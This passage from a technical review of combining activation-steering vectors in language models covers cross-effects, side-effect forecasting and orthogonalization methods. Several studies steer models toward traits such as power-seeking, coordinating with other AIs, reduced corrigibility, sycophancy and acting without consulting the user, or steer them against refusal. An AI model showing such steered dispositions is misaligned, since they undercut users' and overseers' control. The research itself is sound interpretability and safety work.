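| Capitalize the first letter | 75% | 76% | 95% |
| Name the company behind a product | 35% | 30% | 41% |
| Put into the past tense | 89% | 18% | 29% |
| Translate into French | 45% | 16% | 6% |

The composed vector beat the extracted one on seven of the eight tasks, once by a single point, and beat the examples themselves on three. This weakens the case for judging a sum by how closely it matches a joint direction. If the model performs a combined task badly during extraction, the extracted vector will probably carry some of that failure, and the sum may work better because it lacks part of that vector.

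Todd and colleagues suspect that composition worked because choosing a word and transforming it involve separate mechanisms. Two personality traits may not be as separate. Function vectors also act more locally than most steering vectors. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that on Qwen3 they tend to work only at the colon before an answer, and its attempts to induce tasks with them on Gemma 3 failed.

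Shi, Wei and Inoue (2026), in *On the Additive Compositionality of Task Vectors in Vision-Language Models*, ran a similar comparison on models that take images as input. Their "task vectors" are whole activations at the last token of a prompt with three examples, not weight changes. They added the vectors for two questions about an object, such as its color and size, and compared the sum with a vector extracted from the combined question. The table shows accuracies on computer-generated images of simple objects, averaged over the five pairs of attributes that all three models share.

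| Model | Cosine between sum and extracted vector | Accuracy with extracted vector | Accuracy with sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDEFICS-8B | 0.74–0.83 | 73% | 70% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.86–0.90 | 42% | 20% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.85–0.90 | 64% | 21% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the vectors compose additively. This holds for IDEFICS here and for all three models on a second set of images, where the sum scored within about four points of the extracted vector. But the sums performed by far the worst in the two models with the highest cosines in the table, so cosine similarity was a poor guide to behavior. The cosines are inflated because a whole activation includes whatever all the prompts have in common. Even sums of randomly chosen attribute vectors had cosines of 0.62 to 0.82 with the extracted vector. A plain sum also includes that common part twice, whereas the formula for function vectors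 subtracts one copy. The extra copy may have pushed some models too far.

Whether the directions add also depends on the task. In vision models, *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning* (2026) found that vectors for moving and recoloring a shape compose accurately when both start from the same state. For adding several cells to a grid, the summed vectors pointed in roughly the same direction as the combined change but didn't match its length, and the effect of adding a cell depended heavily on the cells already there.

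*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) put examples of two simple tasks in a prompt and asked the model to do both at once. More examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the simple tasks lowered accuracy, because the model often matched the query to an example of one simple task and performed only that task.

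## Behaviors that move together when only one is steered

Some of the interference between two steering vectors comes from the first vector alone. Suppose a "concise" vector raises a model's conciseness score from 5 to 8 but also lowers its expertise score from 5 to 3. An "expert" vector that still adds its full 3 points then brings expertise to 6 instead of 8. The drop from 5 to 3 is called a cross-effect, and attributes that systematically change together in this way are called entangled.

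Cross-effects can rule out a combination of vectors even when their effects add exactly. If each vector raised its own attribute by 3 points and lowered the other by 2, applying both would raise each attribute by only 1 point, and getting the full 3 points would require tripling both coefficients. If each vector lowered the other attribute by 3, no positive coefficients could raise both. The arithmetic is the same as for geometric cancellation, but orthogonal vectors can still have cross-effects, because these can arise in later layers or in the text itself.

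Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* when they used steering to repair the side effects of prompts. They asked models for one style, such as "friendly", and had a judge decide whether the styled reply or a neutral one showed more of each of 13 styles. In 12 cases, they then added or subtracted a steering vector for another style that the prompt had disturbed. On average, the disturbed style moved 19.2 percentage points in the desired direction, but the requested style lost 21.9 points. When Llama-3.1-8B was told to be curious, the judge found its reply more curious than the neutral one in 87% of comparisons. Adding the "informative" vector cut that to 48%, which left the reply about as curious as the neutral one.

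These 12 cases are harder than average because Cho and colleagues chose them for their strong and unexpected side effects. They also didn't try random vectors of the same length, so some of the loss may be general damage from steering.

### Why one vector moves two attributes

The contrast examples may mix the attributes. Suppose 80% of the empathetic examples are also long, against 30% of the neutral ones. If the model represents empathy and length as a sum, the difference in means is

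empathy vector + (0.8 − 0.3) × length vector

and anyone who steers toward empathy also adds half the length vector.

Building vectors from cleaner examples can prevent these side effects. For *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian wrote 100 pairs of texts per attribute that differed mainly in that attribute, then steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of summaries. Each vector generally didn't change the other measured properties. The exception was the toxicity vector, which also made summaries by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model more negative. The sentiment vector didn't change toxicity. Braun and colleagues suggest that the effect runs only one way because negative text needn't be toxic. Safety training may also contribute. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, even the toxicity vector had no effect on toxicity below a coefficient of 2, so an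 unchanged toxicity score under sentiment steering is weak evidence that sentiment doesn't affect toxicity.

Clean examples won't help if the model uses the same internal representation for both attributes. If a single tendency to please the user produced both compliments and agreement, any vector that raised one through that tendency would also raise the other.

The attributes may also constrain each other in the text. A two-sentence answer can't cover ten cases thoroughly, whether a vector, a prompt or training produced it. Many conflicts are less strict. When Cho and colleagues asked a small Gemma model to be friendly, it used more words like "wonderful" and "lovely" and added reassurance and good wishes, which made its replies seem less professional. Every prompt asked for about the same number of words, so length wasn't the reason. A reply can be both warm and formal, but this model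 usually expresses warmth in an informal way.

Two checks help separate these causes. The first is to rebuild the contrast examples with the second attribute held fixed. If the cross-effect disappears, the examples caused it. If it persists, the second check is whether a competent writer can change the first attribute without changing the second. If no writer can, the conflict is in the text itself. Otherwise, the likely cause is how the model represents the attributes.

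### Measuring 67 behaviors at once

The broadest measurement of cross-effects comes from Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They built a matrix with a row for each steered behavior and a column for each of 67 measured behaviors, including empathy, humor, strictness in refusing and asking clarifying questions. They did this for Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. Some vectors failed to change their own behavior, which left 52, 52 and 47 usable rows. Each cell took five steps:

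1. Build a difference-in-means vector for the steered behavior from about 50 pairs of prompts, scale it to length 1 and add it at a middle layer.
2. Find the widest range of coefficients, from negative to positive, that doesn't make the text degenerate.
3. Take 96 prompts, such as coding requests, messages from upset users and borderline harmful questions. For each prompt, generate four responses at each of five evenly spaced coefficients.
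4. Have another model, Gemma-4-31B, score the measured behavior in every response, usually on a scale of 1 to 4.
5. Fit a straight line to each prompt's 20 scores, average the 96 slopes and multiply by the width of the coefficient range.

The slope for one prompt is the usual least-squares formula,

Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where α is the coefficient, ᾱ is its average and s is the score. For example, if the coefficients are −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02 and the average scores are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4, the slope is 10. The range is 0.04 wide, so the cell is 0.4. Half of that change comes from steering away from the behavior, so someone who starts with no steering and goes to the top of the range would see a change of only 0.2.

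After correcting for the large number of tests, 33% of the cells were significant on the smaller Gemma model, 49% on the larger one and 50% on Qwen. A typical vector therefore changed 22 to 33 other behaviors. Most of the changes were small, with a median among significant cells of 0.20 to 0.25 points, or about 0.1 from an unsteered start. But the largest were substantial. On the smaller Gemma model, steering toward clear explanations of policy raised initiative by 1.09 points across the range. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, although this control covered just six cells.

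A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Each cell in this pattern is how much the steered behavior makes the model elaborate, multiplied by how much the measured behavior depends on elaboration. For instance, steering toward initiative also produces more examples and more step-by-step teaching, while steering toward minimal answers reduces both. A measure of how many patterns carry comparable weight was just under 5, compared with 23 to 26 for shuffled data. If effects add, summing many of these vectors would mostly mix the same few patterns of change.

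However, the main pattern doesn't explain most of the individual side effects. For 43% to 50% of the significant cells, more than half of the effect lay outside the pattern, and at least 80% kept their sign after Ong and colleagues removed it. The pattern contributes most of the total because it dominates the largest effects.

Elaboration seems to be constrained by the text itself, since a longer answer has more room for examples. Ong and colleagues ruled out two simple versions of this explanation. Adjusting the judge's scores for response length didn't weaken the pattern, and pairs of behaviors that almost never appear together in unsteered text were no more likely than other pairs to affect each other. But how much a steered behavior contributed to the pattern correlated at 0.93 or 0.94 with how much it changed response length. The controls therefore don't rule out a weaker constraint,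 in which longer responses tend to show more of the other behaviors.

### Effects that reverse with the direction

On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. These reversals replicated well when Ong and colleagues retested them on separate halves of the prompts.

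Cosine similarity can't predict a reversal because, like any symmetric measure, it has the same value for A and B as for B and A. Suppose steering A raises B by 0.4 points, while steering B lowers A by 0.2. A symmetric measure gives the same prediction for both effects, so any nonzero prediction has the wrong sign for one of them. The prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.1, which is off by 0.3 for each effect.

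| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with opposite signs in the two directions | 39 | 95 | 53 |
| Variance explained by cosine similarity | 6.1% | 0.9% | 19.4% |
| Variance explained by the best version of it | 21.5% | 23.2% | 19.4% |

The percentages come from predictions for behaviors that Ong and colleagues left out of the fitting. The best version differed between models, and they could identify it only after measuring the side effects it was supposed to predict.

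Reversals only partly explain these low figures. A symmetric measure gets one of the two signs right in each reversed pair, so it could still get 87% to 91% of the signs right among pairs with significant effects in both directions. Cosine similarity also ignores what later layers do to a vector and how the behavior shows up in text. Developers often check whether a new steering vector is safe by comparing it with the model's refusal direction. In these data, however, vectors more similar to the refusal direction did not produce larger increases in refusals, so a low cosine is no evidence that a vector is safe.

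### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues' own forecast is asymmetric because it describes the steered behavior and the measured behavior differently. The steered behavior is represented by its steering vector v. The measured behavior is represented by a probe r, a set of weights that predicts the judge's score from activations four to five layers later. A matrix W, fitted to ordinary unsteered text, predicts the later activations from those at the steered layer. The forecast is the inner product

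(Wv) · r

Here Wv is a linear approximation of δ, the change the vector produces by the time it reaches the probe. This transformed change matters when researchers inject vectors at separate layers.

A two-dimensional example shows how this allows reversals. Suppose W changes nothing, the steering vectors are orthogonal, with v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1), and the probes are r_A = (1, −0.5) and r_B = (0.3, 1). Steering A then raises B by 0.3 (v_A · r_B = 0.3), while steering B lowers A by 0.5 (v_B · r_A = −0.5).

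The method needs between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered responses per model, compared with about 128,000 steered ones for the full matrix. Ong and colleagues tested it on behaviors whose probes worked reliably. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time on the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

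The forecast's advantage over cosine similarity is much smaller. Cosine similarity got 66%, 75% and 67% of the signs right among its own top tenth, and in a matched comparison the differences were within the margin of error. The forecast is better at ranking side effects from most negative to most positive, and it covers behaviors that have no working steering vector. But its average rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, while repeating the measurements would give about 0.8 to 0.9.

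The size of a side effect depends mostly on which behavior is measured. Ranking behaviors by how much they had moved under other vectors identified the largest effects better than the forecast did, but this ranking requires steering data. The forecast also used some steering data, because the team tuned one setting of W on measured effects from other behaviors. All of these results depend on the judge's scores, which agreed well with a second judge's but met the team's standard for agreement with a human rater on only 4 of 15 behaviors.

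Because W and r are both linear, the formula's forecast for two vectors is the sum of its forecasts for each one. It can therefore show that the first vector shifts the starting point for the second, but it can't predict an interaction between them.

### The extraction method matters

Vectors for the same target can have different side effects. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three models, using 18 datasets that cover nine areas of safety. They steered to reduce refusals, hallucination or bias, and measured entanglement as the root mean square of the changes on all the datasets outside the target area:

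entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Changes of +10, −10 and 0 points give 8.2. The formula counts improvements as well as harm, since both are unintended.

On Llama-3.1-8B, steering with either a difference-in-means vector or a vector from principal component analysis (PCA) substantially reduced hallucinations in which the model makes unsupported claims. The PCA vector also made the model contradict a supplied text less often, while the difference-in-means vector made it do so more often. The extraction method could explain this difference, but the difference-in-means vector also came from multiple-choice examples and was active only at tokens after the instruction, whereas the PCA vector was active at every token. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that superposition may cause entanglement in general, but their experiments can't test this.

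Side effects were largest for social behaviors, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to keep chatting, while scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2%. Other side effects depended on the model. Steering against hallucination made Gemma-2-2B agree more often with left-leaning opinions and Llama-3.1-8B with right-leaning ones.

Entanglement also depends on how strongly the model is steered. Siu and colleagues normally discarded settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering against refusal or hallucination worked better, but entanglement often more than doubled. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also found that side effects generally grow with the intended effect. On both models it tested, no activation steering method beat a prompt on the intended effect without causing more side effects overall.

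### Five vectors and one disposition

Vectors built for different traits can also change mostly the same behavior. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. The vectors targeted autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk-taking and deference. Yap derived each vector from a classifier trained on sparse autoencoder features, then ran the model on 50 tasks.

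The table shows the change in four scores with every vector at a multiplier of 2. Changes are measured in Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Values around 0.8 or more count as large.

| Steered trait | Autonomy score | Tool-use score | Persistence score | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
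| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk-taking | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

Every vector raised autonomy, including the one for deference, which should have lowered it. Yap concludes that all five mainly move a single disposition to act instead of asking the user. The vectors were nearly orthogonal, with no cosine above 0.086, so they don't share one direction, but most belong to different layers, which makes their cosines hard to interpret. The tool-use and risk vectors, which share a layer, had a cosine of −0.065.

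The scoring exaggerates the pattern. A run counts as autonomous if the model never asks the user anything, and as deferential if it asks at least once, so the deference score is the autonomy score reversed. A run in which the model uses no tools also counts as autonomous. That rule probably explains much of the 1.29 for persistence and risk-taking, because Yap found that these two vectors mostly stopped the model from asking without making it do anything else.

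The evidence is better for the other three vectors. Not counting questions to the user, the model averaged 0.30 tool calls per task without steering, 2.10 with the autonomy vector, 1.48 with the tool-use vector and 1.22 with the deference vector. The vectors' effects still differed somewhat, at least at the settings where each worked best. Nearly half of the calls under the autonomy vector ran code, while 88% of those under the tool-use vector were web searches. Yap didn't combine the vectors, but these results suggest that adding the deference vector to balance the autonomy vector could push the model further toward acting alone.

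### How training links behaviors

Entanglement can also appear when developers change a model's weights instead of steering it, which suggests that some of it comes from what the model has learned. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses in a warmer tone without changing the content, then fine-tuned five models on the results. The warm models gave wrong answers to factual and medical questions 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, so warmth training also made the models more sycophantic.

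The link between warmth and errors probably came from earlier training. Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain it, because error rates stayed about the same or fell when Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold rewrites of the same conversations. Factual errors in the warm rewrites are also an unlikely cause, since the rewrites were supposed to keep the facts intact, although the team checked only a sample of 50. Warmth doesn't require errors either, because a reply can be both warm and correct. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned the association from people, who often soften the truth to be kind, or from human raters who rewarded warmth over accuracy, but they didn't test either idea. A steering vector for warmth would need a separate test for the same side effect.

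In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) created such associations deliberately. They trained models on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about a fictional character with two unrelated behaviors. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. The documents alone had almost no visible effect. But when the team fine-tuned the models on only the first behavior, the second appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, depending on the character and the model. Without the documents, it never appeared. Fine-tuning on a similar behavior that the documents didn't mention, such as explaining science like a teacher, produced the second behavior in at most 10% of responses.

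The associations can also form chains. Hahm and colleagues added documents about another character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky. Fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style then made the model recommend whisky in 64% of responses, even though no document mentioned that style and whisky together. Such chains make the source of a side effect hard to trace.

These documents presented the link more forcefully than ordinary text would. The instructions for writing about one character, who loves owls and acacia trees, specified that anyone who doesn't prefer owls has no favorite tree either. The experiment therefore shows that training can link two behaviors, but not how often this happens by accident.

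Steering toward one behavior also brought out the linked one. When Hahm and colleagues added a vector for the first behavior to a Qwen model that had read the documents, the second behavior appeared in up to 60%, 90% and 70% of responses for the three characters. This happened only at certain layers and strengths, and never in a model that hadn't read the documents. After they removed each vector's projection onto the direction for the second behavior, that behavior still appeared in up to 70%, 80% and 60% of responses. These are the highest rates from many settings, and the test used only ten questions per behavior, so the small differences mean little. But the second behavior clearly could appear without overlap between the two extracted vectors. The vector may instead evoke the character, who has both behaviors.

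## Making the vectors orthogonal

If overlapping steering vectors interfere, one remedy is to remove the overlap before combining them. Researchers either make the vectors orthogonal or keep the vectors and change the coordinates that describe the activation. Both approaches address only geometric overlap, so the other causes of cross-effects remain.

### Changing the vectors

The simplest procedure, known as Gram–Schmidt, keeps the first vector and subtracts from the second its projection onto the first. For two vectors u₁ and u₂ of length 1 with a cosine of c, the new second vector is

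u₂′ = u₂ − c u₁

and its length is √(1 − c²). A third vector would lose its projections onto both of the others. At a cosine of 0.87, only 49% of the second vector's length is left. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 doesn't repair it, because its cosine with the original vector is also only 0.49. The result depends on the order, since the vector that comes first stays intact and the later ones absorb all the change.

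Symmetric orthogonalization, also called the Löwdin method, spreads the change evenly. If the rows of a matrix D are the original vectors and G is their Gram matrix, the new vectors are the rows of

D′ = G^(−1/2) D

Symmetric orthogonalization replaces the steering vectors with the closest set of orthogonal vectors of length 1, and the result doesn't depend on the order of the vectors. With two vectors, the method turns both by the same angle in opposite directions. For example, vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.87 are 29.5° apart, so each must turn by about 30° to bring the angle between them to 90°. Each new vector then has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with its original.

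### Changing the coordinates

The alternative is to leave the vectors alone and write the activation h as

h = r + z₁u₁ + z₂u₂

where r is orthogonal to both vectors. In the coordinates z₁ and z₂, each vector has its own axis: adding u₁ raises z₁ by 1 and leaves z₂ unchanged. If p₁ and p₂ are the ordinary projections of h onto the two vectors, then

z₁ = (p₁ − c p₂) / (1 − c²)

and z₂ follows from the same formula with the subscripts swapped.

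Using these coordinates doesn't change what the model receives. Adding α to z₁ and converting back gives h + αu₁, which is plain addition. With a cosine of 0.87 between u₁ and u₂, the activation still moves 0.87α along u₂. The same is true of any invertible linear change of coordinates. The new coordinates matter only if a method uses them to decide how much of each vector to add.

One such method solves for the coefficients that give the requested projections, as Pan and colleagues did. To move 1 unit along the first vector and −1 along the second, the coefficients must satisfy

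α₁ + cα₂ = 1

cα₁ + α₂ = −1

The solution is 1/(1 − c) and −1/(1 − c), or about 7.7 and −7.7 when the cosine c is 0.87. The table compares this solution with the other procedures when a researcher asks for one unit more of the first attribute and one unit less of the second.

| Procedure | Push along the first vector | Push along the second vector | Total movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 0.13 | −0.13 | 0.51 |
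| Gram–Schmidt, rescaled to length 1 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.41 |
| Symmetric orthogonalization | 0.36 | −0.36 | 1.41 |
| Solving for the coefficients | 1.00 | −1.00 | 3.92 |

Gram–Schmidt moves the activation toward the second attribute even though the request was for less of it. Solving for the coefficients is the only method that gives the requested pushes, but it moves the activation a long way. If one unit is 15% of the activation's length, the strength Pan and colleagues used, the total movement is 59% of that length. The large coefficients also magnify errors in the vectors, so an error of length 0.05 in either one adds 0.38 units of unwanted movement.

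### Setting a level instead of pushing

In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine of 0.87 between vectors for power-seeking and for coordinating with other AIs. Their method combines the change of coordinates with two other steps. They developed it mostly on Llama 2 7B Chat, using difference-in-means vectors for those two behaviors and for wealth-seeking, myopia and corrigibility. Each test question has two answers, and the score is the average difference in logits between the answer that matches the behavior and the one that doesn't.

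They begin by finding each vector's steerable range, the range of coefficients over which more steering reliably produces more of the behavior. If f is the score at each coefficient, they choose the interval from A to B that contains 0 and minimizes

½(|min f − f(A)| + |max f − f(B)|) + γ(1 − (f(B) − f(A))/(B − A))

The first part favors endpoints that reach the lowest and highest scores, and the second favors a steep rise between them. They set γ to 0.1. For power-seeking, the range ran from about −0.6 to 0.5, because the score flattened below that range and fell above it. They then relabel the endpoints as −1 and +1, so that full strength has a comparable meaning for every vector.

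Next, they set an activation's position along a vector instead of pushing it by a fixed amount. Let ā be the mean activation on examples that show the trait and b̄ the mean on examples that lack it. For a requested level α, the target and the steered activation are

t = ½(1 + α)ā + ½(1 − α)b̄

h′ = h + [u · (t − h)]u

If the target's projection is 5, an activation with a projection of 2 moves up by 3, and one with a projection of 6 moves down by 1. Applying the step again changes nothing. Stolfo and colleagues used the same principle for format instructions.

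Setting projections one after another fails when the vectors overlap. Suppose two vectors have a cosine of 0.87 and both projections start at 0. Setting the first projection to +1 also raises the second to 0.87. Setting the second to −1 then requires a move of 1.87 units, which lowers the first to −0.63.

Ogasawara and colleagues therefore set the coordinates z₁ and z₂ instead of the ordinary projections. Changing z₂ does not change z₁, so the order in which they are set no longer matters. But the ordinary projections still affect each other. If both coordinates start at 0, setting them to +1 and −1 adds u₁ − u₂, as plain addition does, and moves the activation only 0.13 along each vector. Any advantage over plain addition at the same strength must therefore come from adapting to each activation's starting point.

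### Results for overlapping and nearly orthogonal pairs

The team measured interference in two ways. Sensitivity is the standard deviation of one trait's score as the level of a second trait changes. Range is the difference between the first trait's highest and lowest scores as its level goes from −1 to +1 while the second trait stays fixed. Lower sensitivity and higher range are better.

The table gives averages for five pairs with cosines of 0.62 to 0.87 and for wealth-seeking and myopia, whose cosine is 0.03. In cells with two figures, the first is for setting the measured trait before the other trait, and the second is for setting it after.

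| | Plain addition | Setting projections | Setting the new coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, overlapping pairs | 1.51 | 0.98 or 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Sensitivity, wealth and myopia | 0.44 | 0.17 or 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Range, overlapping pairs, second trait at −1 | 1.55 | 3.22 | 3.22 |
| Range, overlapping pairs, second trait at +1 | 1.79 | 3.04 | 3.51 |
| Range, wealth and myopia, second trait at −1 | 1.97 | 1.70 | 1.72 |
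| Range, wealth and myopia, second trait at +1 | 1.40 | 1.38 | 1.36 |

The full method clearly does better than plain addition on overlapping pairs, but orthogonality doesn't seem to be the main reason. Sensitivity fell by 45% for the overlapping pairs and by 63% for wealth and myopia, which had almost no overlap to remove. Setting the projections alone accounts for most of the gain in range.

Part of the drop in sensitivity may come from weaker steering. In the basic version of each method, going from −1 to +1 moves the activation by twice the length of the difference-in-means vector under plain addition, but only by its length under setting. A second trait that moves the activation half as far will disturb the first trait less. The relabeled ranges may change this ratio.

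The new coordinates mainly make the two traits' sensitivities more even. When a researcher sets two overlapping projections in turn, the trait set first gets a sensitivity of 0.98 and the other gets 0.36, for an average of 0.67. In the new coordinates, both get 0.83. With projections, the weaker trait can also lose most of its range. When corrigibility was set to −1, coordination had a range of 0.22 with projections and 1.54 with the new coordinates.

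A second test on the same model supports the change of coordinates more strongly. GPT-5-mini rated open-ended answers for three overlapping pairs on a scale of 0 to 10. With the second trait at −1, the average range was 1.95 for plain addition, 0.09 for setting projections and 2.24 for setting the new coordinates. With the second trait at +1, the figures were 2.79, 0.16 and 3.29. Setting projections thus had almost no effect on what the model wrote, although it produced a wide range on the multiple-choice questions. The new coordinates' advantage over plain addition is less certain, because at −1 it comes entirely from corrigibility steered alongside coordination. The other five results at −1 are, on average, slightly worse than those for plain addition.

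The benefits also varied between models. On Qwen3-8B, the full method had a wider range than plain addition with the second trait at −1 (0.69 against 0.54) but a narrower one at +1 (0.38 against 0.62). On Llama-3.1-8B, which was steered toward truthful, nontoxic and unbiased answers, setting projections gave the best results on all three tests. It scored 84.0% on truthfulness, against 78.5% for the full method, 54.0% for plain addition and 63.0% for the unsteered model.

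### Warmth without sycophancy

Ogasawara and colleagues' main example is a therapy chatbot that should be warm without agreeing with everything the patient says. The table shows how often the model preferred the sycophantic answer on one set of questions and the warm answer on another.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
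| Both, plain addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, "orthogonal" addition | 51.5% | 42.0% |
| Both, setting the new coordinates | 51.5% | 43.0% |

The full method reduced sycophancy as much as plain addition did and kept 13 points more warmth, but the model was still 18.5 points less warm than it was without steering.

Most of the damage comes from one vector's effect on the other's trait. Steering against sycophancy alone lowered warmth by 35 points, while the warmth vector alone raised it by only 4.5. If these effects add, the pair should score 31.0% on warmth, and simply adding the two vectors gave 30.0%.

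The "orthogonal" addition in the fifth row can't be plain addition in the new coordinates, since that would have given 30.0% again. The paper provides no formula for it. The appendix allows an additive update of the coordinates, which would be equivalent to plain addition, but elsewhere describes orthogonalization as removing one vector's projection onto the other. That would change the vector, as Gram–Schmidt does, and the result depends on which vector is changed. For vectors of length 1 with a positive cosine c, adding the warmth vector and subtracting the sycophancy vector gives a push of 1 − c toward warmth. Removing the warmth component from the sycophancy vector raises the push to 1, while removing the sycophancy component from the warmth vector lowers it to 1 − c − c². The improvement from 30% to 42% fits the first option better, although the appendix's phrase "removing the sycophancy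 trait from warmth" suggests the second.

The examples used to build the vectors probably limit what any of these methods can do. For the warmth vector, the team generated replies with the same content in tones ranging from very cold to very warm. The sycophancy examples came from an existing dataset. Ogasawara and colleagues suspect that some examples show both traits, and they found almost no examples in the region for warm but non-sycophantic replies. They also note that the high-sycophancy and low-warmth examples stay close together in the new coordinates, but this closeness can't explain the lost warmth because it would suggest that lowering sycophancy makes the model warmer.

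### Five personality traits at right angles

Even exactly orthogonal vectors can have large cross-effects. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, built vectors for the Big Five personality traits on Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. They steered toward and away from one trait at a time while the model answered questionnaire items in its own words. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 1 to 5 on all five traits. An effect is the rating when steering toward the steered trait minus the rating when steering away from it. The table averages the published effects over the five steered traits.

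| Model | Vectors | Effect on the steered trait | Largest effect on another trait, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Original | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Symmetrically orthogonalized | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Ministral-8B | Original | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Ministral-8B | Symmetrically orthogonalized | 2.3 | 2.2 |

Orthogonalization reduced the cross-effects by about 15% on Ministral and barely at all on Llama. Steering Llama toward openness with the orthogonal vectors raised openness by 2.9 points, but also raised extraversion by 3.0 and lowered neuroticism by 3.0. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the model moves along a broader social axis, which would fit the single pattern that Ong and colleagues found behind many side effects. The judge may add to the effect by giving a pleasant answer good ratings on every trait. Based on the fractions in the scores, each figure also appears to average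 only eight to ten answers, so small differences between methods mean little.

Gram–Schmidt seemed to do much worse. On Llama, steering toward conscientiousness lowered conscientiousness by 3.0 points, and steering toward extraversion lowered extraversion by 3.1. A sign error is a more likely cause than the order of the subtractions, which is the paper's explanation. Removing projections from a vector can't make it point against the original, because its cosine with the original equals the fraction of the length that remains. Yet the paper reports a cosine of −1.00 for one vector, which means it was reversed. Standard software for this calculation often reverses vectors, which leaves them just as orthogonal to each other. Checking each new vector's sign against its original would catch this error.

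Bhandari and colleagues also report that orthogonalization made the text less fluent. For steering toward extraversion, fluency fell from 4.9 to 3.8 out of 5. The cause is uncertain, because the scores from before orthogonalization come from the group's earlier paper. They also tested two partial methods, one that removed the overlap only between vectors whose cosine was beyond ±0.5 and another that removed half of the overlap. These left cosines of up to 0.47 and 0.53, respectively, but for openness they lowered fluency about as much as complete orthogonalization did. If removing shared components caused the loss, the partial methods should have lowered fluency less.

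The earlier paper, *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, reports that strict orthogonality substantially weakened steering, though it gives no figures, whereas the later experiments found almost no change. The orthogonalization procedure might explain the difference. In the later paper, symmetrically orthogonalized vectors had cosines of 0.83 to 0.94 with their originals, while no Gram–Schmidt vector had a cosine above 0.63. The earlier paper argues that traits rely on shared meaning that the model needs for coherent text. It therefore removed the overlap only for pairs where it was beyond ±0.5, which were extraversion with openness (0.68) and agreeableness with neuroticism (−0.55).

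### Orthogonality depends on the inner product

All these procedures define orthogonality with the ordinary inner product, even though training doesn't favor it over other inner products. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* distinguishes versions of the hypothesis by which representations count as equivalent. If two models count as equivalent whenever they make the same predictions, ordinary angles have no meaning.

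Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed an inner product based on meaning instead. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Language and gender qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. English-to-French and English-to-Russian don't, because a word can't be changed into both languages at once. A causal inner product is any inner product that makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

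To estimate one, Park and colleagues assumed that a random word's value on one concept says little about its value on a separable one. Knowing that a word is French, for example, hardly helps in guessing whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to the formula

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the model's token vectors across its vocabulary. It isn't the only inner product that satisfies their conditions, but it is the simplest to calculate.

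Suppose the token vectors have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the axes. The directions a = (2, 1) and b = (2, −1) have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0.6. Their causal inner product is (2 × 2)/4 + (1 × −1)/1 = 0, so they are orthogonal under it.

In this framework, each concept has a readout direction, used to read it from the output, and a steering vector. For "male to female", the readout direction is the average difference between the token vectors of pairs such as "queen" and "king". Multiplying the readout direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives the steering vector. Park and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, adding this vector changes the probability of its own concept without affecting separable ones. This requires the steering vector for one concept to be orthogonal, in the ordinary sense, to the other concept's readout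 direction, but not necessarily to its steering vector.

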